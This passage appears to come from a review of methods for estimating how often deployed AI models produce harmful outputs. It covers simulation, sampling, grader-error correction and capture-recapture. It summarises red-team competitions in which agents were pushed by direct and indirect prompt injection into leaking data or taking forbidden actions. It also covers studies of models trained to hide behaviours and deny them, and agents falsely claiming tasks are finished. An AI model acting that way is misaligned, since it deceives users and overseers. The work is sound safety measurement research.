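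The next table uses the same data to show how much the ratio between adversarial results and prevalence varies. It gives the number of cases per 100,000 responses in real use for each percentage point of failure on Challenging Prompts.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Sexual content | 12.9 | 8.0 | 22.7 | 16.4 |
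| Violent wrongdoing | 19.6 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Hate | 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

For violence, a constant ratio would have worked fairly well. For hate, the ratio rose almost ninefold in two releases, so a developer that calibrated it on GPT-5 would have badly underestimated hate in GPT-5.2. Some of this change may be due to chance, since the low scores may be based on few failures. The ratio differs even more between categories. For GPT-5.4, one percentage point of failure corresponded to about 20 times as many cases in use for sexual content as for violence. This supports correcting each category separately, but it also shows how wrong an uncorrected comparison between categories can be.

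In the researchers' formal test, simulation beat the Challenging Prompts predictions (p = 0.047), scoring better in 6 of 9 categories. They don't call the result confirmatory because they corrected the Challenging Prompts predictions after seeing the outcomes. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered before release and 0.006 with the blinded forecasts from April. Because the result varies this much with reasonable changes to the analysis, it is weak evidence that simulation is better, though no version suggests it is worse.

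Challenging Prompts differ from red-team findings because ordinary users wrote them and the test repeats known prompts, whereas red-teamers invent attacks and adapt them to the model they are testing. Red-team results could therefore be a worse guide to ordinary use than Challenging Prompts results, because red-team prompts are less like ordinary ones, or a better guide, because a fixed set of prompts can stop producing failures, as the extremism set did. The study tests whether a developer could learn each category's conversion rate from past models and apply it to the next one. On nine categories and three earlier models, that worked no better than reusing the last measured rate. The study doesn't test capture-recapture, a more complex method, because the researchers didn't model how easily failures are found.

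### Public conversations in place of private logs

Researchers without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write new final responses. They then compared the graded results in 19 categories with rates from real ChatGPT traffic.

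About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. In the related comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions this accurate can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they're a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

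Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes some categories harder to grade. For example, a grader can more easily tell that a model has concealed its uncertainty after reading its reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the average error across the categories of misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

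Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate where use has changed most. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such short conversations include few of the long tasks in which agents go wrong.

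The researchers could check their predictions for OpenAI's models against private data. They also graded other companies' models on WildChat, but had no rates from those companies' real traffic to compare with the results.

### Sampling likely violations more often

Reviewers who read a simple random sample of conversations waste most of their time on harmless ones. Social media companies have the same problem with posts that break their rules, and their methods show that a search can be both targeted and unbiased. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs every day.

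Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of views that go to violating content, so a widely seen post counts for more than one that nobody opens. Software that enforces the platform's rules already gives each post a risk score. The measurement system uses that score to decide how likely a post is to enter the sample:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

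Here $C_j$ is the number of views of post $j$, $s_j$ is its risk score, and $p_j$ is its chance of selection on each draw. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero even for posts with a negligible score, so every viewed post can be selected.

An AI model labels each sampled post as violating ($Y_j = 1$) or not ($Y_j = 0$), without using the risk score as a label. The estimate then divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection:

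$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j / p_j}{\sum_j C_j / p_j}$$

Dividing by the probabilities cancels the effect of the targeting. Huggins and Alho weight findings in the same way, but they have to estimate the probabilities from the data. Pinterest sets the probabilities itself, so it doesn't need to assume that it has recorded everything that affects detection.

The earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, of which 320 are harmful, shows what this could do for a chatbot. Suppose a classifier marks 20,000 conversations as risky, and these contain 220 of the harmful ones. The developer reads each risky conversation with a probability of 50% and each of the others with a probability of 4%, or about 49,200 in all. On average, readers find 110 harmful conversations in the risky group and 4 in the rest, so the estimate is

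$$\frac{110}{0.5} + \frac{4}{0.04} = 220 + 100 = 320$$

or 32 per 100,000. Without the weights, the developer would report 114 harmful conversations in 49,200, or 232 per 100,000, about seven times too many.

The estimate from the targeted sample has a standard error of about 51 conversations, compared with 78 for a simple random sample of 50,000. A random sample would have to include about 109,000 conversations to be as precise. The targeted sample finds seven times as many harmful conversations but only halves the number that have to be read. This is because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, each of which counts as 25 in the estimate if it is sampled.

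In production, Pinterest's targeting raised the share of violating posts in its samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. As the example shows, the gain in precision can be much smaller. Dobi and colleagues calculate that, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's weekly average. This is a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. They also say that labelling mistakes and changes in topic often cause more of the daily movement than sampling does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce either.

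A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Whenever Pinterest changes the scoring model, it tests this by running the old and new versions side by side and checking that the estimates agree. Using red-team findings to score conversations is therefore safer than counting them. A developer could train its classifier to give high scores to conversations that resemble known failures, and the weights would keep the red team's preferences from biasing the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similarly skewed sample as a future improvement to deployment simulation.

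### What real conversations leave out

Measuring real conversations requires a person or software to examine what people wrote in private. OpenAI removed identifying details before its study, reported only totals, and included only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, its coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

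These exclusions protect users, or in the case of attachments reflect technical limits, but they also change what the study measures. If a share $e$ of traffic is excluded, then

$$\text{overall prevalence} = (1-e)\,r_{\text{included}} + e\,r_{\text{excluded}}$$

People who want help with a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so excluding those chats could make the estimated prevalence too low. Suppose the included 70% of traffic has 10 harmful responses per 100,000 and the excluded 30% has 30 per 100,000. Overall prevalence is then 16 per 100,000, but a larger sample of the included traffic would only estimate the 10 more precisely. We can't know the size of this error without measuring the excluded traffic, perhaps with software that reports only totals.

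Outsiders also have to rely on the developer, which holds the logs and decides what to publish. Pinterest published its method but kept its prevalence figures confidential. Outsiders are beginning to get some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce, one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and will report to the public as well as to the company. Such a review could show whether a developer's measurements deserve trust, but it wouldn't independently measure prevalence.

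Even if a forecast matches the rate measured after release, both could be wrong. The OpenAI study used the same AI grader for both, so a consistent grading error would affect both and the forecast would still look accurate. Outsiders would need to check the grader as well as the arithmetic.

Some harms are too rare to measure with these methods. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion responses a day, a failure just below that limit would still happen almost 5,000 times a day. Jones and colleagues have proposed ways to forecast rarer outputs, but a sample of ordinary conversations will usually contain none.

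Replay is especially likely to miss attacks by people who adapt to the new model. The old conversations contain attacks that people wrote for the old model, and a new model may have weaknesses that nobody had reason to test. The simulation also stops after one response, whereas an attacker would read that response and try something else. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, but their experiments were preliminary and used ordinary traffic. Logs from after release would include attackers' new methods, though a small group that obtains weapons instructions could do serious harm without noticeably changing the rate of harmful outputs. OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to red-teaming for this reason, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists adversarial auditing alongside simulation.

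## How unevenly failures are triggered and recognised across categories

All four positions assume that some kinds of harmful output are easier to find than others. The case for modelling detection also assumes that recorded features, such as category, explain most of the difference. Category can affect both whether testers trigger a failure and whether anyone then recognises it.

### Success rates by category

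In a competition held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) to break their rules. The attempts covered 22 models and 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives success rates for four kinds of violation and two routes of attack. Testers either wrote to the agent themselves (direct attacks) or hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page (indirect attacks).

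| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | no figure | 7.0% |

Overall, testers caused leaks about twice as often as they produced prohibited content, but the ranking of categories depends on whether the attacks were direct or indirect. Attempts to cause forbidden actions had the lowest success rate in direct attacks and the highest in indirect ones. Conflicting objectives rank second among direct attacks and come last overall only because there is no indirect figure for them.

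Even the ranking of leaks above forbidden actions may come from the mix of attack routes. If the last column is a weighted average of the other two, indirect attacks made up about 42% of attacks for leaks and 36% for forbidden actions. If the share were 40% for both, forbidden actions would have the higher rate, at 17.2% against 16.6%. The rates also depend on the denominator, which here is user sessions. Measured against all attempts, the roughly 62,000 successes amount to only 3.4%.

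A later competition used only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates by setting rather than by category of harm: 4.82% for agents that call tools, 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. Again, the order differs for some models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

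The researchers think coding may have come out lowest because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, while many of the others used simulated tools. If so, part of the difference between settings comes from how they wrote the test.

Some of the unevenness may also come from who took part. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, which was even more concentrated than in the 2022 campaign, where 15% of testers produced 80% of the attacks. One participant wrote a template for telling the agent that it is inside a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the success rates in those scenarios might have been lower, even though the models would have been just as vulnerable.

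Participants also decided which attempts to send for judging, and they sent about a quarter. A successful attempt therefore counted as a failure if the participant didn't notice that it had worked. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployment, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly.

The difficulty remains even when the same attacker is used throughout. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, one AI attacker applied one method to three kinds of harm, but its instructions specified some harms more precisely than others. The table gives success rates across all five target models.

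| What the instructions named | Harm to autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general kind of harm | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| A narrower type | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| One specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Psychological harm ranks first in the top row, second in the middle row and first again in the bottom row, where its rate is almost 1.5 times that for autonomy. The ranking changes partly because a request for one specific harm differs from a request for any harm of that kind. But a report that listed only "psychological harm" and a success rate would not show which row the rate came from. In the researchers' statistical model, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not much less than the 1.31 for changing the target model.

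Dividing failures into finer categories quickly leaves few cases in each. In *SIR* (2026), an automated attacker tried 50 cases in seven categories against three recent models. Attacks meant to disrupt a service succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, and attempts to steal data in 10% to 20%. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only four service disruption cases, so one different outcome would move that rate by 25 percentage points. For three successes in four, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 95%.

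### Tests with known answers

A success rate by category combines the model's susceptibility with the testers' skill. Let $\psi_c$ be the share of attack scenarios in category $c$ in which a failure exists, and $p_c$ the chance that one attempt triggers it. The expected success rate is then

$$\psi_c \times p_c$$

A single rate, like a count of findings, gives only the product of how often failures are triggered and how often they are detected, so 80% × 10% and 10% × 80% both appear as 8%. Competitions can't separate these two factors because nobody knows which failures there were to find. Measuring detection on its own requires a reference set, a list of failures that researchers know exist.

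One way to get a reference set is to plant the failures. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then examined each version 16 times and made ten guesses per run. Each behaviour was planted in four versions, so there were 64 runs per behaviour. In some runs the investigator could only chat with the model, while in others it could also read earlier conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing tool.

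| Hidden behaviour | Found by chat alone | Found with Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs (94%) | 37 of 64 runs (58%) |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs (27%) | 41 of 64 runs (64%) |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

This is the most direct evidence that detection is uneven, since both behaviours were certainly present. It also shows that the unevenness is hard to correct. To allow for missed cases with chat alone, an analyst would multiply the count for animal welfare by about 1.1 and the count for deference by 3.8. With Petri's conversations, the multipliers would be 1.7 and 1.6, so a correction learned with one set of tools would be badly wrong for the other. A detection model can include a separate effect for each combination of tool and category, but it then needs enough findings in every combination.

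Detection also depended on how the model had learned a behaviour. The most successful tool led the investigator to the right answer in 83% to 87% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned it from example conversations. Red-teamers rarely know how a real failure arose, so they usually can't record its origin as a covariate.

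The planted behaviours are general tendencies, and each version had exactly one, so they can't be used to estimate detection probabilities for categories such as weapons instructions and hate speech. They are mainly useful for checking whether one detection probability per category could be enough, and here it wasn't.

### An analogy from software security

Reference sets are more common in software security. In the following studies, AI models search computer code for flaws, so the studies are only an analogy for red-teaming.

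*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models found 44 known flaws in ten small programs. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting had an average recall (the share of known flaws it found) of 68%. Its recall was 100% for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and for several other well-known classes. But it was only 8% for missing limits on resource use, and 0% for four classes, including insecure network connections. An analyst who used the average recall to scale up the count in every class would inflate counts that were already complete, and would still estimate zero flaws in the classes where the model found none.

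The extremes are partly a result of small numbers, since 44 flaws in 17 classes average fewer than three per class. The reference set is also a problem because it came from a scanner made by Snyk, the security company where the researchers work. They acknowledge that treating it as the truth would be circular. In one program, all 25 runs of the Claude models reported a flaw that was not in the set, and the researchers think it is probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in code that never contacts a database.

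Repeating the search would not have shown that it was missing flaws. At the medium setting, Opus 4.6 found the same 25 reference flaws in all five runs. If an analyst treated two of those runs as the work of two teams, the two-list formula would estimate a total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25 flaws, but the reference list has 44.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the code of four add-ons for the website software WordPress. Other people had already published the add-ons' flaws, so no vendor's tool defined the answers. Each model reviewed each add-on with five prompts, three times per prompt. None of the 90 reports on one add-on identified its known flaw, a form of cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in all 15 attempts, although it had found every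 cross-site scripting flaw on the list in Snyk's test.

The difference may be due to size, since the add-on has over 17,000 lines of code and Snyk's programs are small. Correcting by category would still be a problem, because "cross-site scripting" would correctly label both cases even though the detection probability would be near 1 in one and near 0 in the other. Four known flaws are enough to show that such cases exist, but too few to show how common they are.

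### When there is more to find

Detection has varied with what people search for and how, and it may also vary with how much there is to find. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had an AI model plant one, three, five or nine flaws in each file of ordinary code, then asked five models to list them all. The table shows the results for one of the five, Qwen2.5-32B, in two programming languages. Multiplying recall by the number of planted flaws gives the average number found.

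| Flaws planted per file | Recall in C | Average found in C | Recall in Python | Average found in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 4.0 |

In C, files with nine times as many flaws produced less than twice as many findings. An analyst who measured recall of 0.70 on files with one flaw and assumed it stayed constant would estimate 1.3/0.70, or about 1.9, flaws per file when there were actually nine. In Python, the same assumption would have worked well at the lowest and highest flaw counts, because recall fell and then recovered. Recall for the larger Llama-3.3-70B also fell in C, by about half, from 0.94 to 0.46, but rose in Python from 0.51 to 0.59.

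Some of this may be an artefact. Qwen2.5-32B itself planted the flaws, and if it planted fewer than intended in the crowded files, the flaws it never planted would be counted as missed. The published Python results for a third model, Mistral-Small, match its C results to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. All five models are also well behind current models.

Still, the mechanism is plausible for red-teaming. The equation $E[F] = N \times p$ is easiest to use if $p$ doesn't depend on $N$. But a tester who has only an afternoon, or who stops at the first harmful output, will report about the same number of findings whether a category has ten failure modes or a hundred. Raw counts would then understate the differences between categories. Capture-recapture allows for this in principle because it estimates $p$ separately for each category. If a developer instead took $p$ from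 a category with few failure modes and applied it to one with many, it would greatly underestimate the number of failure modes in the second category.

### How grading errors change a rate

Even people can find it hard to recognise a harmful response. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 testers from groups that are often stereotyped tried to elicit stereotypes from language models. Of their 82 attempts, 52 counted as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts are treated as failures and 80% if they are treated as successes.

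With clear-cut grades, the effect of errors is easy to calculate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful responses, $\mathrm{Se}$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of those that it flags), and $\mathrm{FPR}$ its false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake). The observed rate is then

$$o = \mathrm{Se}\,\theta + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\theta)$$

As part of their wider argument about comparing success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

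$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46 \qquad\qquad 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

The grader flags responses from the second system more readily. It misses fewer harmful responses there but raises more false alarms, so its accuracy is the same for both systems. The same can happen with two categories of harm, so a developer that knows only a grader's overall accuracy can't tell whether a difference between categories is real.

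Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{o - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{Se} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the correction Ge and colleagues use for disease surveillance, written with the false-positive rate instead of specificity. In the example, it gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form for AI graders, on the condition that the grader flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. If these two rates are close, the denominator is small, which magnifies any error in the numerator.

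### Graders that disagree about the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* provides measured error rates for graders. The researchers applied eight graders from earlier papers to the same responses from two older Llama models. One researcher also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and judged 48 (4.6%) to be successful attacks. The table shows five of the graders, with percentages calculated from the published counts of misses and false alarms.

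| Grader | Harmful responses recognised, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o rating harm from 1 to 5 | 32 (67%) | 16 (1.6%) | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o answering yes or no by stated criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4.5% |

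GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5 gave exactly the same success rate as human judgements, even though it misclassified 32 responses, because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out. The two rates would differ in a category where one kind of error was more common. The rate also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set at a rating of 3 or more. Counting only the top rating as a success, as some papers do, would have reduced the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

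The errors fell unevenly across categories. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on the newer of the two Llama models, and 14 of those misses were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool has no misinformation category, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. On the same Llama model, it raised 34 false alarms, 32 of them on refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A developer using this tool to compare the two categories would underestimate how often the model produces misinformation and overestimate how often it gives harmful answers about weapons.

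"Error" here means disagreement with one person applying one written standard. That standard counts fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, so an obviously joking article doesn't count. A grader that checks only whether the model complied could disagree with that person and still be correct by its own standard. Of the 76 papers reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so readers often can't tell which standard a published rate reflects.

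Newer AI graders also give different results. *X-AgentRed* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to judge the same scenarios for AI personal assistants. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the assistant, Opus 5 found a harmful outcome in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 in 23.6%. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the figures were 16.4% and 19.6%. Both graders ranked the study's four assistants in the same order, but GPT-5.6 Sol's harm rate was 2.8 times Opus 4.8's when Opus 5 was the grader and 1.2 times when GPT-5.6 was. Each grader found a lower harm rate than the other did for the assistant from its own company. That may be a coincidence with so few models, though Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI graders favour their own outputs.

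A grader can also recognise a failure that the final result doesn't record. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader had written notes about a suspected fault in 125, but the pass-or-fail check didn't use the notes. The defects concerned orders rather than harmful content. The grader did better with faults visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, than with faults that depended on earlier turns, such as losing track of what was in the order.

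No formula can correct the result when a check flags no outputs, good or bad. The check's measured sensitivity and false-positive rate are then both zero, so the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes zero divided by zero.

### Correcting a rare rate

As the earlier example of 50,000 sampled conversations showed, the Rogan-Gladen correction is fragile when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate in a category is 10 per 100,000 responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. By the standards of the table above, this is an excellent grader. In 100,000 responses it flags

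$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 99{,}990 \approx 9 + 100 = 109$$

About 92% of the flags are false. With the right error rates, the correction recovers the true figure of 10. The next table shows how the corrected figure changes if the developer gets one error rate slightly wrong.

| False-positive rate assumed | Sensitivity assumed | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 (correct) | 0.9 (correct) | 10 |
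| 0.0008 | 0.9 | 32 |
| 0.0012 | 0.9 | −12 |
| 0.0010 | 0.8 | 11 |

Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.0008 instead of 0.001 triples the estimate, and assuming 0.0012 makes it negative. An error of a tenth in sensitivity has little effect. This is because the observed rate equals the false-positive rate times the share of harmless responses, which is nearly 1, plus sensitivity times the share of harmful responses, which is tiny.

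The same mistake would barely affect an attack success rate. If the true rate were 20%, the developer who assumed 0.0008 would get 20.02%. A grader that is good enough to compare attacks may therefore be useless for estimating prevalence, and testing it on red-team transcripts wouldn't reveal this.

Errors of this size are easy to make. If experts labelled 10,000 harmless responses to measure the false-positive rate, the grader would wrongly flag ten of them on average, but it could easily flag eight by chance, which would produce the estimate of 0.0008. The experts would need to label about 490,000 harmless responses to reduce the standard error of the corrected rate to 5 per 100,000, which is still half the true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a real case in which the estimated false-positive rate for one catalogue of films rested on only three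 examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing expert labels between harmful and harmless examples to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible. For a harm this rare, almost all the labels would have to go to harmless responses. Having people check every flag, as before, takes much less work. The developer can then divide the nine true flags by the sensitivity to get an estimate of 10 harmful responses.

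### What the developer must know about the grader

Once people have checked the grader's flags, its sensitivity in each category is the quantity the developer needs. Suppose the grader recognises 90% of harmful responses about weapons but 45% of those containing misinformation. If both categories had the same number of confirmed flags, harmful responses containing misinformation would be twice as common as those about weapons.

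Red-team findings are useful for estimating the grader's sensitivity because they provide harmful responses that experts have already confirmed, while a random sample of ordinary conversations would contain too few. But the findings can overstate sensitivity if testers mostly record blatant examples, or if the same grader helped select the findings. Sensitivity should also be estimated on responses from the model under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the grader behaves the same way on each. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a counterexample in Claude 2.1, an older model with a particular way of responding safely that two graders often mistook for harm.

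Unless people check the flags, the developer also needs the false-positive rate in each category. Red-team transcripts are unsuitable for measuring it because their harmless responses are mostly refusals of dangerous requests, which mention bombs and fraud far more often than ordinary conversations do. The rates of 0.6% to 4.5% in the evaluator study come from such responses, and the same graders might have a much lower false-positive rate on ordinary conversations about recipes or homework.

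The number of labelled examples limits how finely a developer can divide failures into categories. If a grader recognises 39 of 48 harmful responses, its estimated sensitivity is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 90%. Split across ten categories, the same 48 responses would leave about five in each. If the grader recognised four of the five in one category, the interval for that category would run from about 38% to 96%. The corrected rate there would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, before allowing for any failures the testers hadn't triggered.

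## Whether overlap between teams reveals what every team missed

Even if graders recognised every harmful response, a developer wouldn't know how many failure modes the testers never triggered. Capture-recapture estimates that number from the overlap between teams. The estimate is reliable only if the teams' searches are independent after accounting for recorded differences such as category. The case for modelling detection therefore depends on how closely real campaigns can meet that condition.

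### Teams that search alike and teams that divide the work

Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, imagine two lists of people from two equally populous regions. List 1 includes 90% of the people in region A and 10% of those in region B, while list 2 includes 10% of the people in region A and 90% of those in region B. Each list contains half the population, but only 18% of the people on list 2 are also on list 1.

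The table applies these numbers to two red teams and 100 failure modes. A team that favours one half of the failure modes has a 90% chance of finding each mode in that half and a 10% chance of finding each of the others.

| How the teams search | Found by each | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a 50% chance of finding every failure mode | 50 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
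| Both favour the same half | 50 | 41 | 59 | 61 |
| Each favours a different half | 50 | 9 | 91 | 278 |

These errors would mislead a developer deciding whether to keep looking. Teams that favour the same half miss 41 failure modes, but the estimate implies they missed only two. Teams that divide the work miss nine, but the estimate implies 187.

We can't tell from two lists alone whether they overlap too much because some failures are harder for everyone to find or because the teams share methods. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) describe similar problems with medical records in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*. Death certificates and hospital records overlap too much because both tend to include the more severe cases, while clinics that exclude patients from neighbouring areas overlap too little.

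AI red-teamers built on the same model are especially likely to search in similar ways. In Snyk's test, five runs of one model all found the same 25 of 44 known flaws. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a project in which Claude models both wrote the instructions for a group of AI agents and checked them for defects. The paper warns that writer and checker could share blind spots, so a final check that found no defects showed only that the instructions were consistent as judged by Claude models.

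### Failures that no team can find

In category A of the running example, team 1 finds 60 failure modes, team 2 finds 50, and they share 30, which gives the correct total of 100. Now suppose there are another 100 failure modes that neither team can trigger, perhaps because they occur only in a language that none of the testers speaks. The true total is now 200, but the estimate is still 100 because the teams' lists haven't changed. Adding more teams with the same gap would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

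The estimate would still be far too low if the extra failures were merely hard to find. If each team had a 5% chance of finding each one, the lists would grow to 65 and 55 on average, with about 30 in common, and the estimate would rise only to about 118.

How much the undiscovered failures affect prevalence depends on how often users trigger them. If each undiscovered failure mode accounted for one response in a million, like the others in category A, prevalence would be 20 per 100,000 responses and the analyst would estimate 10. If hardly any users spoke the language, the error would be small. The analyst can't tell which is true from the teams' lists, but a random sample of real conversations would include these failures as often as they occur.

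### What covariates can repair

Stratification fixes the two-region example. Each region has 50 people, of whom one list includes 45 and the other includes five. The lists share 4.5 people per region on average, so the two-list formula gives the correct total for each region, 45 × 5 / 4.5 = 50. Stratification assumes conditional independence, meaning that among items with the same recorded features, being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other.

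Das and colleagues developed an estimator that can use flexible machine-learning methods in place of the logistic regression of Huggins and Alho, so an analyst doesn't have to guess how each covariate affects detection. But the estimator still assumes conditional independence, and every kind of item must have some chance of appearing on more than one list. They write that without an assumption about how the lists are related, the observed data are "completely uninformative" about the share of the population that the lists captured.

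Covariates also have to be accurate. In the example where both teams favoured the same half of the failure modes, splitting the findings correctly into easy and hard groups gives the right total of 100. But if the analyst misclassifies one in 20 failure modes from each half, the total falls to about 68, not much better than the 61 without any split. The few easy failures misplaced in the hard group produce most of the overlap there, which lowers that group's estimate from 50 to about 20.

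Errors of this size are plausible. In the audit of AI agents' instructions, a panel of four AI models relabelled 18 of the original coder's classified defects. Agreement was high for the category of defect (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and lower for severity (0.46). Even with a kappa of 0.80, at least one of the 18 category labels differed.

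Covariates also can't correct for differences that campaigns don't record, such as whether a failure takes an unusual idea to find or how the model learned it.

### Data that fit different totals equally well

With more campaigns, an analyst can count how many found each failure mode. One that all five campaigns found is probably easier to find than one that turned up once, but the analyst often can't tell from these counts how many were too hard for any team to find, even with very large samples. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes.

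Suppose there are $T$ campaigns, and the chance $p$ that a campaign finds a failure mode varies from one failure mode to another with density $g(p)$. The chance that exactly $j$ campaigns find a given failure mode is

$$P_j = \binom{T}{j}\int_0^1 p^{\,j}(1-p)^{T-j}g(p)\,dp$$

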